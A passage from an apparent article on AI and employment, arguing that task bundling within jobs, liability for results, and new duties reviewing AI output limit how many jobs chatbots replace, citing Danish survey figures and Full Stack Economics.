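The way jobs combine tasks probably matters more. A client who automates blog posts can cancel a freelancer's whole order. But if a marketing employee spends eight of 40 hours a week on the same posts, automating them frees only a fifth of that employee's time. The employer saves a salary only if it has five such employees and four of them take over the fifth's other duties. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

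Liability keeps people employed even where a model does the task well, because someone at the firm has to answer for the result. Full Stack Economics found that clients in law and medicine still paid for human translation, much as clients still pay for specialist writers. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described consisted of reviewing AI output or keeping its use within ethical and legal rules. This work uses up some of the hours the tools save.
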